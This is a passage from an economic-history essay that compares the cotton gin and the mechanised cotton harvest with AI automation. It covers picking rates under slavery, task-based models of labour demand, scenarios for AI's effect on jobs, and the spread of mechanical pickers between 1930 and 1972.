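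The best evidence that new seeds raised picking rates comes from comparisons within single plantations. At Stirling in 1847, 58 people spent four of their 86 picking days on a variety called Mastodon. They picked 32% more on those days, adjusted for the date. The workers and the year were the same, so harsher driving is an unlikely explanation, though four days is a short test. At Oakland, people picking an older variety between 1811 and 1817 averaged 71 pounds a day. In 1839 and 1840, after Mexican cotton had spread, pickers there averaged 147 pounds on the ten days for which the owner recorded how many were picking.

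Baptist accepts that picking rates rose but rejects this explanation. He argues that the gin left two "choke points" in cotton production, growing the plants and harvesting them, and that enslavers overcame both by force. In the hoeing season a fast worker set the pace for a long line of workers, and the overseer could see at once who fell behind. At harvest each person had a quota. The overseer weighed every basket in the evening, whipped those who fell short, and raised the quota once people could meet it.

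His main evidence is the testimony of about 50 survivors of slavery, taken from nineteenth-century narratives and interviews in the 1930s. Israel Campbell's owner in Mississippi set him a minimum of 100 pounds and threatened him with a lash for every pound he fell short. Campbell picked 90 pounds and hid, but soon saw the owner in the doorway with a whip. John Brown recalled that whipping made him increase his picking from 100 pounds a day to 160.

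Baptist also disputes the seed explanation. The plantation books recorded people's output and nothing about seeds, and much of the praise for new varieties came from planters who sold them. British officials took American seed, gins and planters to India, but not slavery, and Indian cotton still could not compete. After slavery ended in 1865, picking rates appear to have stopped rising, even though crop research was expanding.

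Olmstead and Rhode agree with Baptist that planters whipped people for bringing in too little cotton, and they quote planters who did so or threatened to. They disagree with him about whether violence explains the growth in picking rates over six decades. In their 2020 paper, they point out that a picker who knows that a good day will raise tomorrow's quota has a reason to hold back. They then apply a hypothetical rising quota to the real daily weights. Even in the mildest version, where the quota started afresh each season and had only a 50% chance of rising after a day more than 20 pounds above it, people would have fallen short on about three days in four. An owner who enforced it would have been whipping nearly everyone most of the time.

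The few written quotas that the two economists found did not rise steadily either. In 1823 James Tait, a planter in Alabama, expected people to pick 25% more of the Mexican cotton than of Green Seed. In 1824 he lowered his quota because rain had damaged the cotton. This is evidence against a quota that only went up, but it doesn't rule out a looser system in which overseers punished anyone who fell well below what the day's conditions allowed. Much of the testimony would also fit that looser system.

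Some of the evidence fits both accounts. Olmstead and Rhode find that picking rates for coastal Sea Island cotton barely changed, and argue that better slave-driving would have raised them too. But Baptist says that on the coast, custom limited a day's work and the new methods did not apply. The failure in India also fits both accounts, because breeders had adapted American varieties to the South. Even in Mississippi, fresh Mexican seed reportedly gave no more than half a crop at first.

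Picking rates after emancipation are more informative. On two October days in 1866, 20 freed men and women at Oakland averaged 157 pounds a day. The plantation's October average under slavery, between 1811 and 1817, had been 74. The sample is tiny, but the result is hard to explain if the whip was the main cause of faster picking. *Wait a Cotton Pickin' Minute!* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2007) reproduces scattered estimates collected by the economist Stanley Lebergott. Several for the 1850s are about 200 pounds a day, and the two for the 1890s are 200 and 240. These are mostly round numbers and well above the averages in the plantation books. They support Baptist's point that growth slowed, but they show no collapse in picking rates without slavery.

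New seeds therefore probably account for most of the increase. Coercion helps explain why owners received the benefit. When a crop becomes easier to pick, free workers may stop earlier or ask for more pay. Enslaved people could do neither, and one owner, Tait, claimed the gain as soon as the plant changed, setting a higher quota for Mexican cotton.

### Who did the picking

Women and men did almost equal shares of the harvest. In the enlarged dataset that Olmstead and Rhode used in 2020, adult women account for 44% of the daily entries, adult men for 43%, and children for the rest.

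Before 1840, women picked about 2% more cotton per day than men. From 1840 they picked 7% to 11% less than men, although both groups had become much faster. The two economists suggest that men gained an advantage because the new plants were taller and the day's load was heavier. Women picked the most at age 28, about 117 pounds a day, and men at age 29, about 132 pounds. Girls and boys under 15 picked similar amounts.

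Men left the fields more often than women to run the gin, haul cotton or repair roads, which could distort a comparison of how much each picked. When Olmstead and Rhode compare only people picking on the same plantation on the same day, the gap between men and women after 1840 is about 7%. Earlier economists had used the rates at which owners hired out enslaved people to estimate that a woman produced half to two-thirds as much as a man in the field.

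Women picked nearly as much cotton as men, and picking was the task that limited the crop. A planter could put almost everyone he enslaved to work on it, so the cotton boom raised demand for women's labour almost as much as for men's. In the New Orleans slave market, men's prices were only about 9% higher than women's, close to the difference in picking. Prices also reflected other things, including the children a woman might bear, so the match is suggestive at most.

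### Why hand picking alone cannot explain the demand

The gin did not make picking any faster, but the labour needed to pick enough cotton for a pound of lint fell sharply between 1800 and 1860. By 1860, people picked 3.3 to 4.1 times as much seed cotton in a day as in 1800, and each pound of it contained about a fifth more lint. A day's picking therefore supplied four to five times as much lint.

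Picking days still rose, because output grew about 46-fold. Dividing that growth by the gain in cotton picked per day gives a nine- to twelvefold increase in picking days. The enslaved farm workforce in the cotton counties grew roughly twelvefold over the same period, which agrees fairly well with that estimate.

People picked cotton by hand in both 1800 and 1860, so hand picking cannot by itself explain why demand for pickers rose. It meant that growing sales would require human work, but each person also picked more per day by 1860. If the crop had only tripled, planters would have needed fewer picking days than in 1800, even without machines. For demand for pickers to rise, sales had to grow faster than each person's output. This is the stronger condition of the coal argument, and it will also apply to any task that AI leaves to people if better tools speed it up.

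Demand for cotton also determined what a day's picking was worth to a planter, which was the weight of lint multiplied by its price. In Olmstead and Rhode's series, the real price of cotton fell by only about a quarter between 1800 and 1860, so a day's picking became three to four times as valuable. This fits the near-tripling in the price of an enslaved man. Baptist instead says the real price fell to a quarter of its 1800 level. In that case, a day's picking would have been worth little more in 1860 than in 1800, and the rise in slave prices would be much harder to explain.

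The mills' growing demand kept the price from falling much further, but it did not protect growers whose costs failed to fall with it. India's peasant farmers also relied on hand labour, which was no easier to mechanise than the work in Mississippi. But Baptist notes that cheaper American cotton had crushed their export trade by the 1830s. Foreign buyers would no longer pay a price the farmers could accept.

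## When automating one task raises demand for the others: the economic models

Demand for pickers grew because cotton sales grew faster than the amount each person could pick. A two-task model shows how much sales have to grow for this to happen, and how much of that growth a machine can cause by making one task cheaper.

### A model with two tasks

Suppose one unit of lint takes *a* hours of cleaning and *b* hours of picking, and both tasks pay the same hourly wage. Competition keeps the price equal to the cost, so the price is the wage times (*a* + *b*). Sales are proportional to the price raised to the power −ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand.

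A machine then starts to clean cotton for free, and the price falls to the wage times *b*. The ratio of the old price to the new one is *R* = (*a* + *b*) / *b*.

1. Sales grow by a factor of *R* to the power ε.
2. Each unit still takes *b* hours to pick, so picking hours grow by the same factor.
3. Each unit now takes only 1/*R* of the labour it took before, so total hours change by a factor of *R* to the power (ε − 1).

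Since *R* is greater than 1, picking hours rise at any elasticity above 0. Total hours rise only if the elasticity is above 1. The results below assume that cleaning and picking each take one hour, so *R* is 2.

| Price elasticity (ε) | Picking hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | −50% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | Double | No change |
| 2 | Four times as many | Double |

Demand therefore rises for the steps machines can't do as long as people buy more when the price falls. But the industry can still lose a lot of work, as it does here at an elasticity of 0.5.

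#### Machines that cost money

If machine cleaning costs as much per unit as half an hour of labour, the price falls from 2 to 1.5 instead of to 1. At an elasticity of 2, picking hours rise by 78%, but total hours fall by 11%. Total hours now rise only if the elasticity is above 2.4.

A machine that is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces is the worst case for labour. It removes their task but hardly lowers the product's price, so it creates little extra work elsewhere. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation".

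#### Workers who are scarce

So far the wage has stayed the same however many hours the industry wanted. Suppose instead that a 1% higher wage brings in 1% more hours of work, and that the machine again costs nothing. The result for pickers then depends on whether the people who used to clean cotton can pick it.

| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaners can become pickers: picking hours | +59% | +152% |
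| Cleaners can become pickers: wage | −21% | +26% |
| Cleaners cannot become pickers: picking hours | +26% | +59% |
| Cleaners cannot become pickers: pickers' wage | +26% | +59% |

In the left-hand column, with the same machine and the same buyers, pickers' pay rises by 26% if cleaners can't switch to picking. If they can, picking hours grow more, but pay falls by 21% because the cleaners compete for the work.

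*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the whole economy, includes the same mechanism. Displaced workers add labour to the tasks that machines cannot do, so the faster they move into those tasks, the less those tasks limit output.

### What the machine replaced

The table applies the model to the worker-days needed to pick and clean a 500-pound bale, before and after a planter bought a powered saw gin. The figures exclude the cost of the gin.

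| Method the saw gin replaced | Worker-days per bale | Output at ε = 0.5 | Total work at ε = 0.5 | Output at ε = 2 | Total work at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand cleaning | 515 to 17 | 5.5 times | 0.18 times | About 900 times | 30 times |
| Foot gin | 35 to 17 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 4.2 times | 2.1 times |

Picking work grows in line with output. The growth in the hand-cleaning row at an elasticity of 2 is implausibly large, because it exceeds the crop's entire growth between 1793 and the 1850s, which was about 400-fold and happened largely for reasons other than the gin. If the calculation starts from the foot gin instead, the gin explains roughly a quadrupling of output.

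Neither row includes the work of growing the crop. If that took another 30 worker-days per bale (a guess), then at an elasticity of 2, output would rise 1.9-fold from a foot-gin baseline and about 130-fold from a hand-cleaning baseline. A machine can lower the price only by the share of the cost that it removes, so a forecast for AI also has to start from the tools people already use. An AI system that drafts contracts saves less time in a law firm that already has good templates than in one that writes each contract from scratch.

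### Demand that saturates

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the Boston University economist Bessen derives the same threshold, an elasticity of 1, for a technology that speeds up all the work in an industry. Bessen also explains why the elasticity changes over time.

People have many uses for a good such as cloth and value some more than others. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but will buy curtains only if cloth is cheap. When the price is high, people go without cloth for most uses, so a price cut lets them afford many more. Once cloth is cheap, they already buy it for nearly every use, and a further cut raises demand only a little.

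For example, suppose the values of all possible uses are spread evenly between $0 and $10, and people buy for every use worth more than the price. In the table, hours at a price of $8 are set to 100.

| Price | Share of uses met | Elasticity | Hours, if all the work speeds up | Hours on a small task that does not speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 20% | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| $5 | 50% | 1 | 156 | 250 |
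| $2 | 80% | 0.25 | 100 | 400 |
| $1 | 90% | 0.11 | 56 | 450 |

The fourth column rises and then falls, as employment did in the industries Bessen studied. The last column levels off but never falls. Saturation therefore stops work on the remaining task from growing but doesn't reduce it. A decline requires something else, such as better tools for that task or a machine that does it.

Bessen estimates elasticities from long runs of American data. For cotton cloth the elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Later, sales grew more slowly than output per hour, and mills weaving broad cloth cut their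 production workers from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011.

Bessen's curves fit the data very closely, but the fit is weaker evidence than it appears because prices fell and sales grew for most of two centuries. A smooth curve would fit well even if other changes caused much of the growth. Bessen calls the elasticities "very rough". The broad pattern is more secure, because employment in all three industries rose for decades while productivity grew quickly, and then employment fell.

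His figure of 2.13 for cloth can also be used to estimate the elasticity of demand for lint, which was only part of what it cost mills to make cloth. If lint was a third of the cost, a 3% fall in its price lowered the price of cloth by 1%, and the elasticity of demand for lint was about a third of 2.13, or 0.7. At that elasticity, replacing foot gins with saw gins would have raised picking by about two-thirds but reduced the total work of picking and cleaning by about a fifth. Demand is also less responsive to savings on any other task whose product is a small part of what the final customer buys. Even a large saving on the paperwork for a new house, for example, won't lead people to buy many more houses.

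Bessen expects AI to increase employment where it serves large unmet needs and to reduce it where buyers already have most of what they want. He limits this forecast to 10 or 20 years, because markets may saturate and AI may take over whole occupations. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) adds that many workers may have to move to new industries and learn new skills even without mass unemployment.

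### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists usually study automation with *task models*, in which production requires a set of tasks and firms assign each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. In the best-known version, developed by Acemoglu and Restrepo, automation lowers demand for labour because machines take over tasks that people did (the *displacement effect*), but it also raises demand for labour on the remaining tasks because cheaper production lets output grow (the *productivity effect*).

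In the two-task example, displacement removes one hour of cleaning for each unit originally sold. At an elasticity of 2, the productivity effect adds three hours of picking, so total work rises from two hours to four. At an elasticity of 0.5, the productivity effect adds 0.41 hours, so total work falls to 1.41 hours.

The two-task model leaves out the new tasks that technology can create for people. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, estimate their effect by comparing 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% more new tasks, its relative wage rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. These comparisons between groups leave out any productivity effect that raised everybody's pay.

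Acemoglu and colleagues also warn that a tool can lower workers' wages even when it makes them better at a task they already do. This can happen when demand for the task is inelastic, because fewer workers can do all the work that buyers want.

#### Tasks that can replace one another

The two-task model assumes that extra cleaning cannot make up for missing picking. Other tasks can substitute for each other more easily. For instance, a company with very cheap automated telephone support might redesign its service to send out fewer technicians. Economists measure how easily tasks substitute for each other with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two tasks when their relative cost changes by 1%. It was practically zero for picking and cleaning cotton.

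When producers can substitute the automated task for the human one, a cheap machine increases total sales but reduces the human work per unit sold. If both elasticities are constant, hours on the human task rise only if the price elasticity of demand is higher than the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks. Cotton easily met this condition because its elasticity of substitution was about zero, but an office task might not.

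The usual argument for optimism assumes low substitution between inputs. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes a 2015 passage by Autor that makes this argument. He writes that most work needs several inputs that cannot stand in for one another, so better performance on some tasks will "almost necessarily increase the economic value of the remaining tasks". But those tasks can become more valuable while the number of jobs falls, if demand for the product is inelastic.

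### Tasks that depend on one another

An AI exposure score usually adds up a job's exposed tasks as if automating one didn't affect the others. Three recent models drop that assumption.

#### O-ring automation

In 1986 a faulty rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer later used it as the example for a theory of production in which one bad step ruins the whole product. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The value of the worker's output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together.

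In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas models a job with four tasks and a worker with eight hours to do them. Each hour spent on a task adds 0.5 to its quality. With two hours per task, every task has a quality of 1, and so does the output. If a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the others.

| Tasks automated | Hours per human task | Quality of each human task | Output, machine quality 1 | Output, machine quality 0.6 |
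|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.33 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | None | None | 1 | 0.1 |

In Gans and Goldfarb's model of a job with four tasks, output rises by about 40% when a machine takes over one task at only 60% of the worker's original quality, because the worker does the other three better. They call this the "focus" mechanism. If the machine takes over two tasks and matches the worker's original quality, the worker produces four times as much value and labour income can rise, even though an exposure score of 50% would suggest that half the work is about to disappear.

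The last task is also hard to automate in the model. A worker who spends all eight hours on it reaches a quality of 4, so replacing that worker would not raise output until the machine was four times as good as the worker originally was. A firm might still accept lower output to save the wage.

The example depends on quality rising in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends four hours on a negotiation instead of two probably doesn't get a result twice as good. If extra time could raise quality only to 1.2, automating two tasks would raise output by 44% instead of quadrupling it. Workers may also use the freed time to serve more customers, in which case the two-task model applies again. Imas makes the same point about demand. If each of ten workers becomes ten times as productive and customers buy no more than before, the firm needs only one of them.

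Imas also argues that the number of tasks in a job affects whether a firm will automate it. If a firm spends $10 million to automate one of a worker's 20 tasks, it saves only some of that worker's time, but if it spends the same amount to automate the last human task, it saves the whole wage. He therefore thinks long-distance truck driving is at greater risk than management consulting, although consultants have higher exposure scores. His argument implies that each automated task can make a job more valuable, up to the point where the firm has the strongest reason to automate what is left.

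#### Chains of steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and colleagues study the order in which people do the steps of a job. Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI might do the three middle steps in sequence, and the data scientist would check only the report. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps a *chain*. A chain of any length needs only one check, but each added step makes an error in the final result more likely.

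Suppose, using invented numbers, that each check takes 10 minutes and that the AI has to restart the chain after a failed check. The AI succeeds 90% of the time at finding the data, 50% at building the analysis and 90% at drafting the report. The data scientist could build the analysis in 15 minutes.

- If AI does only the analysis, it needs two attempts on average. Checking them takes 20 minutes, so the data scientist should do this step personally.
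- If AI finds the data and drafts the report while the data scientist builds the analysis, the total is about 37 minutes: 11 for checking the data, 15 for the analysis and 11 for checking the report.
- If AI does all three steps as a chain, it succeeds 40.5% of the time and needs about 2.5 attempts, or 25 minutes of checking.

The firm therefore gives the analysis to AI even though the person is better at it. A task may go to AI just because AI can do the steps before and after it, which is a serious problem for the comparison with cotton.

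An exposure score doesn't account for the order of the steps. If AI is 90% reliable on each of three steps, they need about 14 minutes of checking when AI does them in a row and about 33 when human steps separate them. Demirer and colleagues find signs of this pattern in records of how people use Anthropic's AI. The steps AI does cluster together more than they would by chance, and AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. For a given share of exposed steps, AI also does less of the work where those steps are scattered.

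The main weakness is that the American database of job tasks doesn't record the order in which tasks are done, so the researchers had a language model generate it. They found similar patterns in business processes that practitioners had put in order.

#### Jobs that are hard to split

A firm may be able to automate a task and still need the same person to do the whole job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. If the firm loses little by separating the tasks, the job is a *weak bundle*. AI takes one task, and the person keeps a narrower job. Labour then loses work if demand for the product is inelastic enough. If the firm would lose a lot by separating them, the job is a *strong bundle*. AI helps with one task, but the person still provides the whole service and keeps a larger share of the revenue.

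Garicano, in *The task is not the job*, lists three things that make a bundle strong.

- **Unpredictable needs.** A routine customer call can turn into a difficult one, and passing it between AI and a person is expensive.
- **Learning across tasks.** Someone who has done one task may do the next one better.
- **Shared responsibility.** If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, clients and regulators want to know who answers for mistakes.

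Travel agents show what can happen to a weak bundle. Online booking removed their routine work, and employment is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The remaining agents plan complicated and expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano concludes that those who stayed earn more because automation removed the weak part of the job. Some of the rise may come from lower-paid agents leaving, which raises the average without raising anyone's pay.

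Picking and cleaning cotton were also a weak bundle. Planters could separate the two tasks without loss, because experience with a gin didn't make workers better at picking.

Firms can also regroup tasks into different jobs after automation. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Giving simple tasks to an expert wastes expensive time, but anyone else who takes them on has to work out what the expert has already done. A machine with standard inputs and outputs makes splitting the job more attractive.

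The expertise that the remaining tasks require also affects pay. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes work by Autor and Neil Thompson on this question. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify and wages can rise while employment falls. If software takes over the hardest part, more people can do the job, so employment can rise while wages fall. The job's exposure score could be the same in both cases.

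### What ends the rise

Work on a remaining task stops growing once demand for the product is saturated, and it can end if that task is automated too. Even if the work continues, new workers can enter and erase the gain in pay.

#### Automation of the remaining task

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that partial automation can be the cheapest arrangement permanently. AI improves with more data and computing power, but each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. A firm may be able to build a good system cheaply but find it very expensive to make that system almost perfect, so it stops early and has people handle the remaining work.

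They test this on 420 tasks that involve interpreting images, using a survey of 3,778 experts to find out how accurately each task must be done. For individual firms, automation saves money on tasks that account for about 11% of the wages spent on this work, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. When many firms share one system, they can split the cost of making it more accurate, so automation saves money on many more tasks and usually leaves people only a small part of each. The rising cost of accuracy can therefore explain why some human work remains, but not why much of it would.

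Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which carrying out a task produces data that can later train AI to do it. If tasks are strong complements, people have to keep doing the tasks AI cannot yet do, which generates the data needed to automate them. Wages rise at first and then stagnate as people do a shrinking share of the tasks. If tasks can replace one another easily enough, AI may stay concentrated in a few of them, and wages can keep growing.

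A task that everyone needs becomes more valuable while machines can't do it, but contrary to the usual view of complements, demand for the task also produces the means to automate it. Picking cotton by hand had no such feedback, because a century of it left no record a machine could learn from. The model also predicts that the last tasks take a very long time to automate, so the rise in wages could last for much of a career.

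#### New workers

The table with scarce workers showed that pay for the remaining task can fall when displaced workers can do it. Automation may make this more likely by making the task easier to learn. In a 2026 talk, summarised in *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), Garicano said that the real threat to workers is the splitting of jobs. Once AI does most of a job, many more people can do the "shell" that is left, and the extra pay for scarce skills collapses.

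### Scenarios in which AI does almost half of cognitive work

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, an arm of Anthropic, applies a task model to the American economy up to 2030. The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers have management, professional, sales and office jobs, and AI can do some of their tasks. All other workers, such as electricians, have jobs that AI doesn't affect directly. The model uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, which makes tasks complements, but published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

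The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it saves. Unless marked otherwise in the table, figures are for the start of 2030 and compare each scenario with an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
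| Wages in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Workers' share of national income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and creates no new tasks for people. Demand rises strongly for work that AI cannot do, but the higher wages go to people in non-cognitive occupations. Cognitive workers still do more than half of the cognitive tasks, but they earn less because too many of them compete for those tasks and few can quickly move into other occupations, such as electrical work. In the long run, once workers have moved, everyone in the model earns the same wage, which is typically higher than without AI.

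Wages in the other occupations also rise less because former cognitive workers move into them. In the model's demand equation, a 32% rise in GDP would raise those wages by about 75% if nobody could enter these occupations. The newcomers help hold the increase to about 34%.

A shortage of machines and computing power can reduce the gain for workers as a whole. In the substantial scenario, average wages would rise by about 5.5% if firms could get all the capital they wanted at the old price. With a limited supply, owners of capital receive higher returns and average wages rise by only about 2%. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is 0.5% higher than without AI, so nearly all of the extra GDP goes to owners of capital.

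Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for these scenarios. The large wage gain outside cognitive jobs depends on their assumption that robots will not improve rapidly before 2030. If robots did improve rapidly, workers in noncognitive jobs would lose some of their protection, as cotton pickers did when machines could pick cotton.

### Conditions to check in each case

Gans suggests turning an exposure score into a forecast by asking, among other things, which tasks remain, what expertise they need and how elastic demand is. The table below adds the baseline, the earlier trend and the time until the next machine, and its last column gives the answers for cotton between 1793 and 1860.

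| Condition | What to measure | Cotton |
|---|---|---|
| The machine removes a large part of the cost | Cost compared with the method people actually used before | About half the picking and cleaning time, if it replaced foot gins |
| Buyers respond to the lower price | Growth in sales beyond the earlier trend and other causes | Unclear, because mill demand was already growing fast |
| Sales grow faster than output per hour on the remaining task | Hours spent on that task | Yes: 46-fold growth in output from 1800, against a four- to fivefold rise in lint per picking day |
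| Total work grows as well | Hours on all tasks, including the automated one | Probably, but not because of the gin alone |
| The machine cannot absorb the remaining task as part of a chain | Which steps come before and after it | Yes, the gin had no effect on who picked |
| Few newcomers can do the remaining task | Training time, barriers to entry and pay | Yes, after Congress banned the import of enslaved people |
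| The workers can claim part of the gain | Wages, hours and freedom to leave | No, the owners took it |
| The remaining task stays manual for a long time | Years until a machine does it | About a century and a half |

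## The mechanisation of the cotton harvest, 1930–1972

In a 1931 demonstration at Waco, Texas, the Rust brothers' machine picked a bale of cotton in a day. Large-scale production of mechanical pickers began only 17 years later, in April 1948, when International Harvester, a farm-machinery company, opened a factory in Memphis. Matthews reports that people picked all of Louisiana's crop by hand in 1948 and less than 0.05% of it in 1972. For the United States as a whole, the USDA Economic Research Service's *Statistical Summary of Charges for Ginning Cotton and Selected Services* puts the hand-harvested share at 77% in the 1955–56 season and 2% in 1970–71.

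### Why machines could not pick cotton

Unlike a wheat harvester, which cuts down the whole plant, a cotton picker has to leave the plant standing and healthy because more bolls will open in the following weeks. It also has to take the fibre without leaves or stems, which discolour it and lower its price. In Texas, where the plants were short and thin, farmers could use strippers, machines that pull everything off the stalk, but these did not work in the Mississippi Delta. Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* counts more than 1,800 patents for harvesting machines in the century after 1850.

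Many inventors tried to pick cotton by suction. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* describes a 1924 contest near Dallas in which International Harvester set a suction machine against an experienced field hand. A mule pulled the machine and four men each held a hose. After an hour the field hand was more than 50 yards ahead, and his cotton was cleaner.

The design that eventually worked uses spindles, thin rods that poke into an open boll and turn, winding the fibre around themselves. A part called a doffer then combs the fibre off. Barbs helped a spindle grip the fibre but made the fibre hard to remove, and smooth spindles often failed to grip. In 1927 John Rust remembered that cotton picked in the morning dew used to stick to his fingers. He licked a nail, twirled it in absorbent cotton and found that the fibre wound on, which showed that a wet, smooth spindle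 could pick cotton.

To test the idea, the brothers fixed ten cotton stalks to a plank, and their machine picked 97 of the 100 tufts. It did far worse in a real field. Even after the successes of the 1930s, the spindles bent, plant sap gummed them up, and the cotton came out full of leaf. John Rust later told *Fortune* that he knew his machine "wasn't commercially feasible."

International Harvester also wetted its spindles, but its engineers found a barbed design that would release the fibre, which Rust had thought impossible. They mounted the picker on a tractor that drove down the rows in reverse, so that the spindles reached the plants before the tractor could knock cotton to the ground. The company announced in December 1942 that the machine was ready for production, but the wartime government then refused it permission to build a factory.

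Matthews says the 1931 machine picked as fast as 75 people, but that figure fits a test done two years later. The table uses his rate of 100 pounds of seed cotton per person per day, or 15 worker-days per bale.

| Demonstration | Reported output per machine | Hand pickers needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Rust, Waco, 1931 | 1 bale a day | 15 |
| Rust, Stoneville, Mississippi, 1933 | 5 bales a day | 75 |
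| Rust, Stoneville, 1936 | 400 lb of seed cotton an hour | 40, over a ten-hour day |
| International Harvester, Mississippi, 1944 | 7.75 bales a day (eight machines picked 62) | About 116 |

The 1933 figure is uncertain. Invention & Technology gives the output as 2,500 pounds a day, which equals five bales only if that is the weight of lint. If it is the weight of seed cotton, the machine matched 25 people. All four figures also come from short runs, and a machine that kept breaking down would have replaced far fewer people over a season.

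### Tractors and sharecroppers

Tractors could plough and plant cotton long before any machine on the market could pick it, so the crop went through a second partial automation in the 1930s. Its effect was very different from the gin's because of the way southern landowners hired labour.

After the Civil War, many landowners divided their plantations into small plots. Families known as sharecroppers each worked a plot for a year in return for part of the crop. Heinicke and Grove (2005) argue in *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization* that these year-long contracts were insurance for the harvest. Nobody knew in spring when the bolls would open or how many dry hours there would be for picking. Farmers in the South-East had about a fifth as much harvest time as growers in the dry West. A landowner with families living beside the fields could start picking as soon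 as the cotton was ready, and the families had some protection against unemployment.

Under this system a tractor saved the landowner little. It could do a family's spring work, but he had to keep the family on the land because he needed it for the autumn harvest. Informed observers in the 1920s therefore expected landowners to keep their tenants and mules until someone produced a mechanical picker. Whatley (1983), in *Labor for the Picking*, gives two reasons why the change came earlier. The Depression and New Deal farm policy made it easier to find workers for the harvest alone, and the New Deal policy also raised the value of the right to farm land without guaranteeing tenants a share of the gain.

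The policy came from the Agricultural Adjustment Administration (AAA), which paid farmers to grow less. In 1933 it paid cotton growers about $179 million to plough up 10.5 million acres. Landowners were supposed to share the money with their tenants, but few did. Depew, Fishback and Rhode (2013) find in *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* that the programme played a significant part in displacing Black and white sharecroppers, although the landowners' AAA contracts forbade this. By their estimate, which Matthews quotes, a 10% increase in payments reduced the number of sharecroppers by 1.4% to 1.9%. The payments also helped landowners mechanise. The sociologist Neil Fligstein, in *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites*, describes how large owners took the subsidies, planted less cotton, bought tractors and removed their tenants.

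Cotton acreage fell from 43.2 million acres in 1929 to 22.8 million in 1939, according to the USDA's *Field Crops and Vegetables*. The crop fell only from 14.8 million bales to 11.8 million, because each acre yielded more. Picking work depends on the weight of the crop, so it fell by about a fifth, while ploughing and hoeing depend on acreage, which fell by almost half. Even without tractors, a larger share of the year's work would have fallen in the harvest season. Tractors gave landowners still less reason to support families through the spring.

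Tenants farmed 82% of the cropland in the Mississippi Delta in 1930 and 58% in 1940. Many who lost their plots could still find work at harvest time, but no longer had a place to live or an income for the rest of the year. Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma*, a study of race in the United States, predicted that Black farm workers would increasingly become seasonal workers, and that even seasonal work would dwindle if machines took over hoeing and picking.

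Picking was thus still essential, but it no longer gave pickers a year-round living. The 1930s are a poor test of what tractors would do in a growing market, because the government was paying farmers to grow less cotton. But they show that partial automation can hurt workers even when their most important task is still done by hand, if employers had kept them all year because they needed them for that task.

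### When a machine became cheaper than pickers

In 1940 Mississippi planters paid an average of $0.57 per 100 pounds of cotton picked. The rate rose to $1.10 in 1941, as the army drafted young men and war factories hired others, and reached $2.80 in 1948. International Harvester's analysts estimated that machine picking cost the same as hand picking when the hand-picking rate was about $2.50.

| Year | Hand-picking pay per 100 lb | Hand-picking pay per bale | Gain from using a machine, per bale |
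|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | $0.57 | $8.55 | −$28.95 |
| 1941 | $1.10 | $16.50 | −$21.00 |
| 1948 | $2.80 | $42.00 | $4.50 |

The break-even figure came from a company that wanted to sell machines, and applying it to 1940 leaves out wartime inflation. But even at half that cost, a machine would have been more than twice as expensive as hand pickers in 1940. The Rusts would probably have struggled to sell their picker in the 1930s even if it had never broken down.

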